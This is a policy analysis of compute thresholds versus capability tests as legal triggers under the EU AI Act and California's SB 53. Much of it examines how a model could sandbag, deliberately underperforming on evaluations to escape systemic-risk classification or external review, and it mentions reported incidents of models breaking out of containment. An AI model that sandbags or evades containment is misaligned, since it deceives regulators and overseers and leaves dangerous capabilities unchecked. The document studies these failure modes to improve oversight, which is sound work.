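The EU and California both count the compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training, and developers have started to report it in detail. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models, even includes the 32 chips that ran other models to grade answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. But an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more ability than one used for pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and maths benchmarks as they would have from about ten times more compute.

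Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 1.75 × 10^24 to teach it to reason. The second stage is 20% of the total, about the same share as for DeepSeek's R1. The total is 8.75 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold. On maths and science, however, the model may now perform like one trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, in which case the total would not reflect most of the improvement, even though it includes every operation.

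No existing threshold counts inference compute, the operations a finished model uses to reason for longer or to try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length.

That example is only an illustration, but it roughly agrees with an earlier estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Villalobos and Atkinson found a developer could cut the compute needed to run a model to about a tenth by using ten to a hundred times more compute to train it. If the trade also works in reverse, a developer could use between a tenth and a hundredth of the training compute and have the model use about ten times as much compute on each answer.

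Barnett argues that if a model needs a huge amount of inference compute to become dangerous, only people with large clusters can use it that way, and regulators may already be watching those clusters. This protection may not last, because the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Even at the slowest of these rates, a task that costs $100,000 to run today would cost about $1,200 in two years.

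Adding inference compute to the count would be awkward because it depends on how the model is used, and the developer can't know at release how much computation customers will use for each request. A regulator could set the trigger by the most computation a developer allows per request, but the developer can't enforce that limit once people can download the model and run it themselves.

Through distillation, a smaller model can gain most of the ability of a larger "teacher" model, but the EU doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the smaller model's total. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI.

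*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 86% on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, against 85.7% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. The paper puts the difference in training compute at nearly 60,000-fold, but that ratio is misleading because it appears to count only the distillation and not the earlier training of the small model DeepSeek started from. If both models had learned from the same amount of text, the difference in size could account for a ratio of at most about 29. Still, the two models effectively tied on the test, so a large gap in size had stopped mattering for this kind of mathematics.

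Distillation requires a large model to copy from, so somebody has to train one before anyone can reproduce its abilities with less compute. A compute trigger may therefore catch a dangerous capability when it first appears and miss only the copies. That makes the trigger of some use as a warning, but of little use as a control if other people have the copies.

Scaffolding can turn a modest model into a capable agent, as *Beyond Training* points out, and writing it takes no training compute. AI companies also spend a lot of compute on trial runs to find the most efficient way to train, according to Transformer, and the compute used in failed experiments doesn't count towards the total for the model that benefits from them. A company with a large research budget can therefore produce a strong model and accurately report a low training-compute figure.

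### Too many models above the line

Compute thresholds also catch models that probably need no special attention. Epoch AI estimates that 33 models were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it can't rule out another 22. Its list ends in mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. The list also counts each large training run only once, leaving out the many variants that developers build from it.

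The 33 models include GPT-4 from 2023, Inflection-2, and several models from Mistral, Nvidia and Huawei that were never among the most capable in the world. Nine have compute estimates below 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close enough to the threshold that a modest error could move them across it. Three of them, Sora and two versions of Google's Veo, generate video, so they can do harm but are unlikely to help anyone make a virus.

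Only two of the models, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have a numerical estimate above 10^26. Many of these figures are guesses based on test scores or the developer's resources. In its *AI Models* database, Epoch considers estimates labelled "speculative" accurate only to within a factor of 30, so a model with a speculative estimate of 10^26 could have used anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

Forecasts of how many models will exceed the thresholds vary widely, but all of them rise. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* expects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its more cautious scenario gave about 10 by 2027, and its most aggressive one about 80. The main forecast assumed that the compute for the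 largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, so it will be too high if other companies are as sparing with training compute as McCandlish says Anthropic is.

### Raise the line or lower it?

A threshold that misses DeepSeek's model and catches GPT-4 seems to need changing, but in which direction depends on what it is for.

To cover every model with a given capability, a law would have to lower its compute threshold as training methods improve. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take about 10^23 in 2026. The European Commission already uses 10^23 FLOP to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, so the EU's two tiers would merge, and the heavier duties would apply to at least 324 models by Epoch AI's May 2025 count. Most of these would be older models that used that much compute but can do far less.

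If the law is meant to catch the most advanced current models, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. With fivefold growth each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2024 becomes 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Two reasonable readings of the law therefore give thresholds that differ by a factor of 2,500 after two years.

The text of the AI Act supports raising the threshold, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act's purpose supports this less clearly, because a model that could help somebody make a nerve agent in 2024 can still do so in 2026, however many better models there are by then. Erben and colleagues reply that a given capability can become less dangerous as society adapts, for example when defenders have AI tools of their own. That is plausible for hacking, where people can find and fix flaws before attackers use them.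 It is harder to believe for biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to arrive than a software update.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that a regulator with limited staff can examine each one properly. At every review, officials would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and what is known about efficiency. They would also have to allow for training compute roughly doubling in the six months between reviews.

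They considered tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would update automatically, but developers would find it hard to plan around, and a leading company could influence everyone's threshold by choosing what to disclose. As older capabilities spread to smaller models, they would lower the threshold only as a last resort, preferring other legal means, including the Commission's power to designate individual models.

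The case for the recommended threshold of 10^26 was originally good. Companies had generally put their efficiency gains into training even larger models, so the best models were also the ones trained with the most compute. The case looks weaker now because, if most of this year's Claude models are below 10^26, the threshold would miss some of the models it was meant to identify, while still covering Grok 3. Twice-yearly reviews might have caught the problem, but only if companies had told the reviewers how much compute they were using.

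The Commission has not yet followed the advice. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). This year's EU amendments to the AI Act left the duties for systemic-risk models on schedule, according to the National Law Review. Ansari notes that the Act gives no formula for updating the threshold, so it can stay out of date until the Commission acts.

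### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks compute thresholds have a problem that choosing a better number wouldn't fix. *Beyond Training* summarizes her as arguing that they are shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence doesn't support. She holds that the same amount of compute can mean different risks at different times, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also don't account for what happens after training, when a model's abilities depend on how people use it.

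Her point about stability is hard to dispute after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and defenders of thresholds mostly don't. They argue that a rough indicator can still be good enough to decide whom to look at first. Pistillo and colleagues, whom *Beyond Training* describes as more sympathetic to thresholds, want regulators to combine them with capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from October 2024, answers the point about reasoning models by suggesting that laws could count reinforcement learning or even inference compute. They could also cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, as versions of California's failed bill SB 1047 did. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge". This second option is also a capability trigger, so someone would have to test whether a model below the threshold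 was similar, and the model could underperform on that test.

The defence rebuts the claim that thresholds are useless, but it means giving up the claim that training compute alone can identify dangerous models. As capability depends more on inference and clever training methods, regulators have to rely more on tests.

### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal for company-based triggers with Ramakrishnan, objected to compute thresholds on economic grounds in April 2024. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that governments adopted them because they needed a simple number that would make AI legible to officials. But compute is a cost, and companies try to reduce costs. American banking law can sensibly impose more rules on banks as they grow, because banks generally want to grow anyway. AI developers would like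 to use less compute for the same result even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

He expected pressure across the industry to use compute more efficiently. Startups, universities and Chinese companies can't get enough chips, and a small gain in efficiency saves the largest companies millions of dollars. One of his examples was an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one eighteenth as many parameters. That doesn't quite prove his point, since a smaller model can take just as much compute to train if its developer uses more text. He also described how Sakana AI, a Japanese company, merged existing open models into a better one with very little new training.

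Ball concluded that regulators have two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold, it will apply only to the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities unobserved. If they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry. He would drop compute as a trigger for regulating models, though he accepted reporting requirements at the frontier. He wanted amendments to existing law, voluntary technical standards and better guidance on testing instead.

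Transformer replied that thresholds should only select models for testing, as Koessler and her colleagues also proposed. Without some filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt startups far more than a threshold they never reach. Other filters seemed worse. The number of users, for instance, is known only after a model's release. The article proposed setting the threshold just above the current generation of models, testing the next generation, and raising the threshold again if nothing dangerous turned up.

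Transformer has the better argument about the cost of testing everything, because Ball's alternatives would improve the tests but don't settle which of the thousands of new models should take them. Events have favoured Ball on efficiency. Transformer's reply was that the most capable language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so dangerous capabilities would appear there first. That fairly described 2024, but Grok 4 and the Claude models of 2026 are exceptions at the very top of the field, where the defence of compute thresholds most depends on the pattern.

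The two sides are also partly talking about different dangers. Transformer focused on catching a new capability the first time it appears, and explicitly set aside what to do when it reaches smaller models. Ball was mainly asking about that later stage. A threshold somewhat below the largest training runs can still catch new capabilities reasonably well, as long as leading developers keep using a lot of compute. None of the proposals to change the threshold solves the later problem, because any threshold low enough to catch future smaller models that match today's best would also catch hundreds of harmless ones.

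## Where do capability tests return inside a compute-based law?

The EU's AI Act has ways to correct its compute threshold when it catches harmless models or misses dangerous ones. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is too weak to count as a systemic-risk model, and the European Commission can classify a strong model below the threshold as one. Both corrections depend on evidence about what the model can do, and much of that evidence is likely to be test scores. A model could therefore still influence which duties apply by underperforming on those tests, even though it can't change how much compute was used to train it. Test scores also largely determine which safeguards a systemic-risk model needs, and they affect where the Commission sets the threshold for later models.

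### Arguing a model out of the class

Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official text, a provider notifying the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP may also argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider may try to rebut the presumption that its model matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and should include benchmark results.

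The provider bears the burden of proof. Its arguments must call the presumption "manifestly" into question, and the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP presumably has an easier case than one whose model used 9 × 10^25. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The duties for systemic-risk models apply throughout, so a provider can't delay them by submitting a weak rebuttal.

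A provider can't rely on its safeguards either, because the European Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep managing. By the same logic, low scores from a version trained to refuse dangerous questions shouldn't count for much.

The benchmark results can be actual or forecast. Because the notification is often due before training ends, many rebuttals would have to rest on forecasts, which developers make by testing smaller models and extrapolating. A model that doesn't exist yet can't sandbag, or deliberately underperform, but the developer chooses which small models and benchmarks to extrapolate from, and individual skills don't change smoothly enough with compute to be forecast well. If a model crosses the threshold only through later training, its provider can submit the model's own scores, which sandbagging could lower.

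Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The most advanced models score around 80 on a broad benchmark. This model could score 79 but deliberately scores 60. The company reports its compute correctly and on time, submits the 60 in good faith, and argues that its model is well behind the leaders. If the Commission accepts the score, the model leaves the class.

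The Commission also strongly advises providers to submit other information, including the model's design, the number of parameters and training examples, how the developer selected the data, the training techniques, and the tools the model will use. Most of this describes how people built the model, so poor test answers don't change it. An official could use it to question a score as low as 60 for a model with a modern design trained on 8.3 trillion well-chosen tokens.

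A compute-based law allows rebuttals because compute predicts capability only loosely. Some models, such as Grok 3, score poorly for the compute they used, so a false claim that a model is less capable than its compute suggests could easily be believed.

After a successful rebuttal, the provider must notify the European Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. This seems to cover a provider that unknowingly submitted a sandbagged score. But someone would first have to discover the error, and the provider's duty to evaluate the model for systemic risk ends when the Commission accepts its arguments. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but not a list of models whose providers successfully rebutted that classification, so outside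 researchers might not know which ones to check.

A provider can also use accurate scores to get a dangerous model exempted. The Commission doesn't treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, so a provider whose new model is as capable as a leading model from 2024 could honestly show that the new model is far behind today's best.

### Adding a model below the threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk class whatever its training compute. But the European Commission currently recognises a duty to notify it only when a model's compute exceeds the threshold or the model results from a sufficiently large modification of one with high-impact capabilities. A developer that reaches the frontier with 4 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has no duty to report the model, so the Commission has to find it and may miss it.

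The European Commission can then designate the model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that already qualify. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Examples in an explanatory passage that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER V* include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use.

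Sandbagging doesn't affect all of these. Underperforming on a test can't hide that ten million people use a model, or that its provider has connected it to a payment system. But user numbers are a poor guide to whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, and a model with a few thousand users might be the more dangerous one. Officials still need evidence of capability to judge that risk.

Sandbagging is a greater problem for capability tests used to designate a model below the compute threshold than for those used in a rebuttal above it. In a rebuttal, the provider has to make the case, so ambiguous evidence keeps the model in the systemic-risk class. Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case, so ambiguous evidence leaves the model out. A sandbagging model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to underperform convincingly enough to overcome a legal presumption, while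 one trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP only has to avoid giving the Commission reason to designate it.

The Commission's power to test models is of limited help in deciding whether a small model belongs in the systemic-risk class. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the provider's documents and answers are insufficient, or it can investigate the systemic risks of a model in that class. Officials who only suspect that a small model belongs in the class would have trouble using the second ground, because it covers models already in the class. They could perhaps use the first, but they would have to ask the provider for information before testing the model.

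The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel in June 2026 for two-year terms to advise on model classification, evaluation methods and other subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. They first met in person on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes discussions that day about the scope of the panel's first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

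So far the panel has contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. These incidents are useful evidence because they show what a model did when it may not have been trying to look weak. If a model scores poorly on hacking tests and then escapes from a test environment, the escape shows that the score understated its ability. But incidents reveal only the models that act on their abilities, and a patient or obedient model might never cause one.

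LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, in which the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 and work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models later. That order is understandable, since the threshold affects many more companies, but it leaves the rules for small, capable models as they were when the Act passed.

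### What the tests decide after the trigger

Once a model is in the class, its provider has to evaluate it and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it should do this. The Commission says providers that don't sign must instead tell the AI Office how they intend to comply. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its remaining risk acceptable, and the safeguards depend on its capability tier. A model that underperforms in evaluations may therefore get the safeguards meant for a less capable model, even though the compute trigger worked.

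The Code's fairly demanding testing rules require elicitation to minimise the risk of sandbagging and to meet two minimum standards. Testers must draw out at least as much capability as the relevant criminals could, and they must test the model with the kind of tools it will have in use. The first standard resembles Barnett and Thiergart's argument about misuse, and is just as little help with models that might cause harm on their own.

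Testing teams should also get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. That would let them try the noise test and the detectors that don't work through a chat window. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and calls for enough staff and computing time to repeat runs and find software bugs or refusals that lowered a score.

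Signatories must then add a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, among other uncertainties. In the earlier biology example, a five-point margin would have caught the model that scored 58 against a limit of 60. But the Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, and a model that expected one could aim for a lower score. The rules' effectiveness also depends on the elicitation methods available, so a company can comply fully with the Code and still miss a model that sandbags carefully.

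Developers' reported testing methods also differ in what they can detect. The Future of Life Institute compared developers' disclosures with the Code's elicitation rule and noted that some biology and other weapons-related results count success in any of five attempts. This corrects substantially for chance failures, raising the score of a model that succeeds on 30% of tries to about 83%. But if a model fails on purpose every time, five attempts reveal no more than one attempt would.

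The Code also requires a report to the AI Office with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 5% of the transcripts contained a visible sign of sandbagging, the chance that none of five samples would show it is 0.95^5, or about 77%. The Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, and it probably should whenever a low score is used to justify lighter safeguards.

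### Where low scores reduce the checking

Some provisions of the Code reward low scores more directly. A signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model for a particular risk if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company then doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model for monitoring after release.

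This is a sensible way to avoid testing every small update from scratch, but it removes the outsiders who might notice that a model is sandbagging. Suppose a reference model scores 50 on a virology benchmark, and its successor could score 70 but sandbags and scores 49. The successor meets the score condition, so the people best placed to question its score may never see the model.

The other conditions offer some protection. The company must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, must not know of differences in design or capability that could materially increase the risk, and must leave a wide enough margin for measurement error. A company would struggle to claim that a new model trained with five times the compute of its reference had no relevant differences, whatever its score. A successor improved through a small amount of clever reinforcement learning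 might meet the conditions more easily.

The duty to protect a model from theft has a similar exemption for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one already available for free. But if the model deliberately underperformed in testing, the company may leave a valuable and dangerous model poorly guarded, and theft is much harder to undo than a missed evaluation. The Code sets out no detailed test procedure for this exemption, so the AI Office should ask any company relying on it how it knows the comparison is right.

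During development, companies can also run lighter tests that don't have to meet the Code's full standard for elicitation. They schedule these at set points, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. The results help them decide whether to do a deeper assessment early. Sandbagging could delay that assessment but not avoid it, because a full one is due before the model goes on the market.

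### What the AI Office can test itself

Article 92 allows the AI Office to run its own evaluations instead of relying on a company's scores. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the Commission request access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees have, which is enough to run the noise test and to train the model on correct answers.

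The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, where the integrity of the evaluation depends on it. Without a record of the questions, the company can't train its next model to fail them. This helps against sandbagging by the developer, but rather less against a model that underperforms without the developer's direction, since the model still receives every question and may recognise it as a test.

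Finding testers may be harder than getting access. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous twelve months. People who know how to get a frontier model to perform at its best have often learned by working with a frontier company, so a strict reading of this rule would shrink an already small pool. The AI Office faces the same difficulty with the external evaluators that companies hire under the Code. In July, it consulted experts from 19 organisations on a proposed system for scoring these evaluators' qualifications and independence, and some raised concerns, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

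The Office's own tests also come later in the process. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, and Mondaq reports that one set covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. The Office can move on to testing if the information it gets is insufficient. But after a sandbagged evaluation, the documents could be complete and truthful and still reach a false conclusion, so officials would have little obvious reason to call them insufficient. An alert from the scientific panel would be a better starting point, because the Office could then investigate the risk without first finding a problem with the documents.

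In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This requires both an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage, so an alarming test result might not be enough if the provider had followed every rule.

### Moving the threshold

When the European Commission updates the compute threshold under Article 51, it can also add benchmarks and other indicators. To decide whether 10^25 is still the right number, officials need to know what models of different sizes can do, which they learn largely from the measured capabilities of earlier models.

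A simplified calculation shows how hidden ability could distort the answer. Suppose scores on a test of dangerous skills rise by 20 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, starting from 50 at 10^25 FLOP:

score = 50 + 20 × log10(compute / 10^25)

If officials consider a score of 65 dangerous, the right threshold is about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If every model underperforms by 10 points, the measured scores start from 40, and officials would set the threshold at about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the right figure. A model trained with an amount of compute between the two figures would not trigger the law, even if it never sandbagged and its developer reported its compute accurately.

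Models are unlikely to all underperform by the same amount. If only a quarter of them did, spread evenly across the range, the average would fall by 2.5 points and the threshold would be about a third too high. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about algorithmic progress. Officials setting the threshold can also review months of public use, during which a model would have had to hide its ability from paying customers. Sandbagging probably does less damage here than in a rebuttal, where a single low score can decide a model's status.

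Delay in updating the threshold is the more immediate problem. The chairs who oversaw the Code's safety chapter wrote, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold might have suited the handful of models it covered when the Act passed, but could soon become unsuitable. As a growing number of ordinary models cross 10^25 FLOP, more providers have a good reason to file a rebuttal. Each rebuttal replaces a simple count of compute with a judgement about capability, so leaving the threshold unchanged makes the law depend more on capability tests.

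The Commission has collected scientific advice on what to measure. Six studies published by its Joint Research Centre in October 2025 include a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and one on using a model's reach as a criterion. Adding benchmarks to the Act could bring in strong models with low compute figures, provided the models did not underperform on the tests.

### California's fixed boundary

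California's SB 53 has no comparable procedure for contesting coverage. A low score on a capability test can't exempt a model, so California's coverage rule is better protected against sandbagging than the EU's.

This leads to both kinds of error. A large model stays covered even if its developer proves it harmless, and officials can't add a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. McCandlish's account of this year's Claude models suggests that the second problem is already considerable. The state's yearly reviews of the definitions will also need evidence of capability, but the reviews can't change any model's status by themselves.

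Capability tests still matter in California once a model is covered, because the risk assessments that large developers must carry out depend heavily on the model's test results. If a model sandbagged those tests, the developer's legal duties would stay the same, but it would have little reason to think the model needed stronger safeguards.

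## Which combination of triggers misses fewest dangerous models?

A law can use training compute and capability tests as triggers in four basic ways. It can cover a model based on compute alone, based on test results alone, when either trigger is met, or only when both are. Few legislatures would deliberately require both, but a law has that effect if it presumes that models above a compute threshold are covered and always lets a low test score rebut that presumption.

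### Four rules and a hundred dangerous models

An example with invented numbers shows how much the four rules differ. Suppose 100 models are dangerous, and 20 of them used less training compute than the threshold. Ten percent of the dangerous models sandbag undetected, at the same rate above and below the threshold. Testers correctly identify the rest as dangerous.

| | Doesn't sandbag | Sandbags undetected | Total |
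|---|---|---|---|
| Above the compute threshold | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Below the compute threshold | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The law misses the fewest dangerous models if either trigger is enough, because only the 2 models that are small and also sandbag escape. Compute alone misses the 20 small models, and tests alone miss the 10 that sandbag. Requiring both triggers misses 28, because a model can then escape by being small or by sandbagging.

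More generally, let b be the share of dangerous models below the compute threshold and s the share that sandbag undetected. The shares missed are:

- compute alone: b
- tests alone: s
- either trigger: b × s
- both triggers: b + s − b × s

Compute alone therefore misses fewer dangerous models than tests alone when b is smaller than s. This is true whether or not sandbagging depends on model size, but the formulas for the combined rules assume that it doesn't. If all ten sandbagging models were large, the either-trigger rule would miss none and the both-triggers rule would miss 30. If all ten were small, the either-trigger rule would miss 10 and the both-triggers rule would miss 20. Accepting either trigger never misses more dangerous models than the better trigger alone, and requiring both never misses fewer than the worse trigger alone.

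The example makes both triggers look more reliable than they are. Weak prompts and missing tools also produce low scores, so s should include every dangerous model that scores too low for any reason. Ansari found that regulators rely on developers to report their own compute, so those figures can be wrong too. If developers gave false figures for 4 of the 80 large models, compute alone would miss 24 dangerous models. The either-trigger rule would miss 2.4 on average, because tests would still catch most of the misreported models.

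Which share is larger depends partly on the threshold. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says, b could easily be more than half for California's threshold. It is probably much lower for the EU's. Nobody has a good estimate of s. A regulator who can't tell which share is larger has good reason to accept either trigger, because that rule works well whichever is larger.

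### When a whole generation sandbags

Unlike in the example, sandbagging could affect several models at once, because models of the same generation learn from much of the same text and their developers use similar methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that developers could cause sandbagging by mistake. They might try to remove a dangerous skill but only hide it, or train a model not to refuse openly and end up with one that quietly underperforms. If several companies adopted the same flawed technique, their models could all underperform on the same tests.

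Suppose there are ten generations of 100 dangerous models each. No model sandbags in nine of the generations, and every model does in the tenth. The overall sandbagging rate is still 10%.

| Rule | Missed in each of the nine ordinary generations | Missed in the tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tests alone | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Either trigger | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Both triggers | 20 | 100 | 28 |

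The averages are the same as before, but a regulator who relied on tests alone would now miss an entire generation of dangerous models. The regulator would also have no accurate test result from that generation to compare the others with. A compute trigger limits the misses to 20, which is a strong reason to keep one even if tests usually work better.

Compute triggers can also fail for a whole generation of models at once. A new training method could let every developer reach the same capability with far less compute, which might put, say, 80 of the 100 dangerous models below the threshold. A compute trigger alone would then miss those 80, while the either-trigger rule would miss 8 if the usual 10% of them sandbagged. This failure would be fairly easy to notice, though, because developers like to advertise good results from cheap training.

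### What the extra coverage costs

We now add 900 harmless models to the example. Sixty are above the compute threshold, and tests wrongly flag 2% of the 900, perhaps because those models cheated.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, of 100 | Harmless models captured, of 900 | Models to test before deciding coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Tests alone | 10 | 18 | 1,000 |
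| Either trigger | 2 | About 77 | 860 |
| Both triggers | 28 | About 1 | 140 |

Covering models that meet either trigger catches 8 more dangerous models than using tests alone, but also covers about 59 more harmless ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than about seven times as bad as needlessly covering a harmless one. The tradeoff is surely worthwhile if coverage means notifying a regulator and running some tests, but less obviously so if it means years of expensive security.

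The 860 tests are a bigger obstacle. If the regulator could test only a tenth of the models below the threshold, chosen at random, it would catch about 2 of the 20 small dangerous ones, which is hardly better than using compute alone. A law that accepts either trigger can therefore still miss most small dangerous models because nobody tests them.

The EU's system has this weakness, and its rebuttal procedure can also exempt large models. Suppose the European Commission accepted rebuttals for a quarter of the eight large sandbagging models and tested a tenth of the small ones. It would miss 2 large models and about 18 small ones, for a total of 20, the same number it would miss using compute alone.

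### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler make the most detailed case for using compute as an initial filter. They argue that a filter must use a metric regulators can measure easily and early, which rules out capability tests and, before release, the number of users. They rate eleven possible metrics in what they call a first-pass ranking. Training compute gets "high" for ease of measurement, difficulty of circumvention and external verification, but only "medium" for correlation with risk. Capability tests get "medium to high" for correlation with risk, but only "low to medium" for difficulty of circumvention.

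Heim and Koessler propose that compute should trigger scrutiny and a few precautions, while test results should determine the safeguards. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and proceed to a full assessment only if it does. They call the argument over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because a regulator needs both.

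Timing is another argument for the filter. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, and by then somebody may have stolen it. Belfield accepts, however, that regulating by capability would be more direct. Belfield also expected the burden to be small because only a few companies could do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This is less convincing now than it was in 2024, at least for the EU's threshold, which dozens of models have crossed.

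*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) takes much the same view. Three of its four authors are from the Institute for Law & AI, and the fourth is Heim. The paper describes two ways a law could add capability tests to a compute threshold. It could require tests of models above the threshold, or it could use test results to bring models below the threshold under regulation.

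These two designs miss very different numbers of dangerous models. In the example, a compute filter makes the developers of 80 dangerous models notify the regulator and run tests. If only a high score then brings safeguards, 72 models get them and 28 don't. For safeguards, this is the both-triggers rule. The either-trigger rule, under which a model can qualify by compute or by test score, misses 2 if somebody tests all the small models.

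Heim and Koessler partly avoid this problem by allowing precautions as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold, so all 80 large models would start with some precautions. But they would let companies drop those precautions if evaluations showed they were unnecessary, so the eight sandbagging models would lose theirs because of their false scores. They list sandbagging as a weakness of capability tests, but they don't discuss how it would affect this step.

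A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a safety buffer because improvements after the main training run can have the same effect as 5 to 30 times more training compute. They also mention proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold, in case developers split up a run or outsource part of it. Another option is to use capability tests only to adjust the threshold over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers tests useful for this but unsuitable as the main trigger for pausing AI development, because they can't find unknown dangers. A single sandbagging model would then have little effect on the threshold, because its score would be one of many.

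### Tests as the main trigger

The best argument for a capability trigger is that it measures what regulators are worried about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that thresholds match the purpose of the law by default. If legislators want to prevent misuse of a particular skill, they should first consider tests of that skill. The report also notes that outsiders may be able to repeat a capability test, while checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's hardware. Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may decide that it doesn't. The report cites an earlier New York AI law as a warning.

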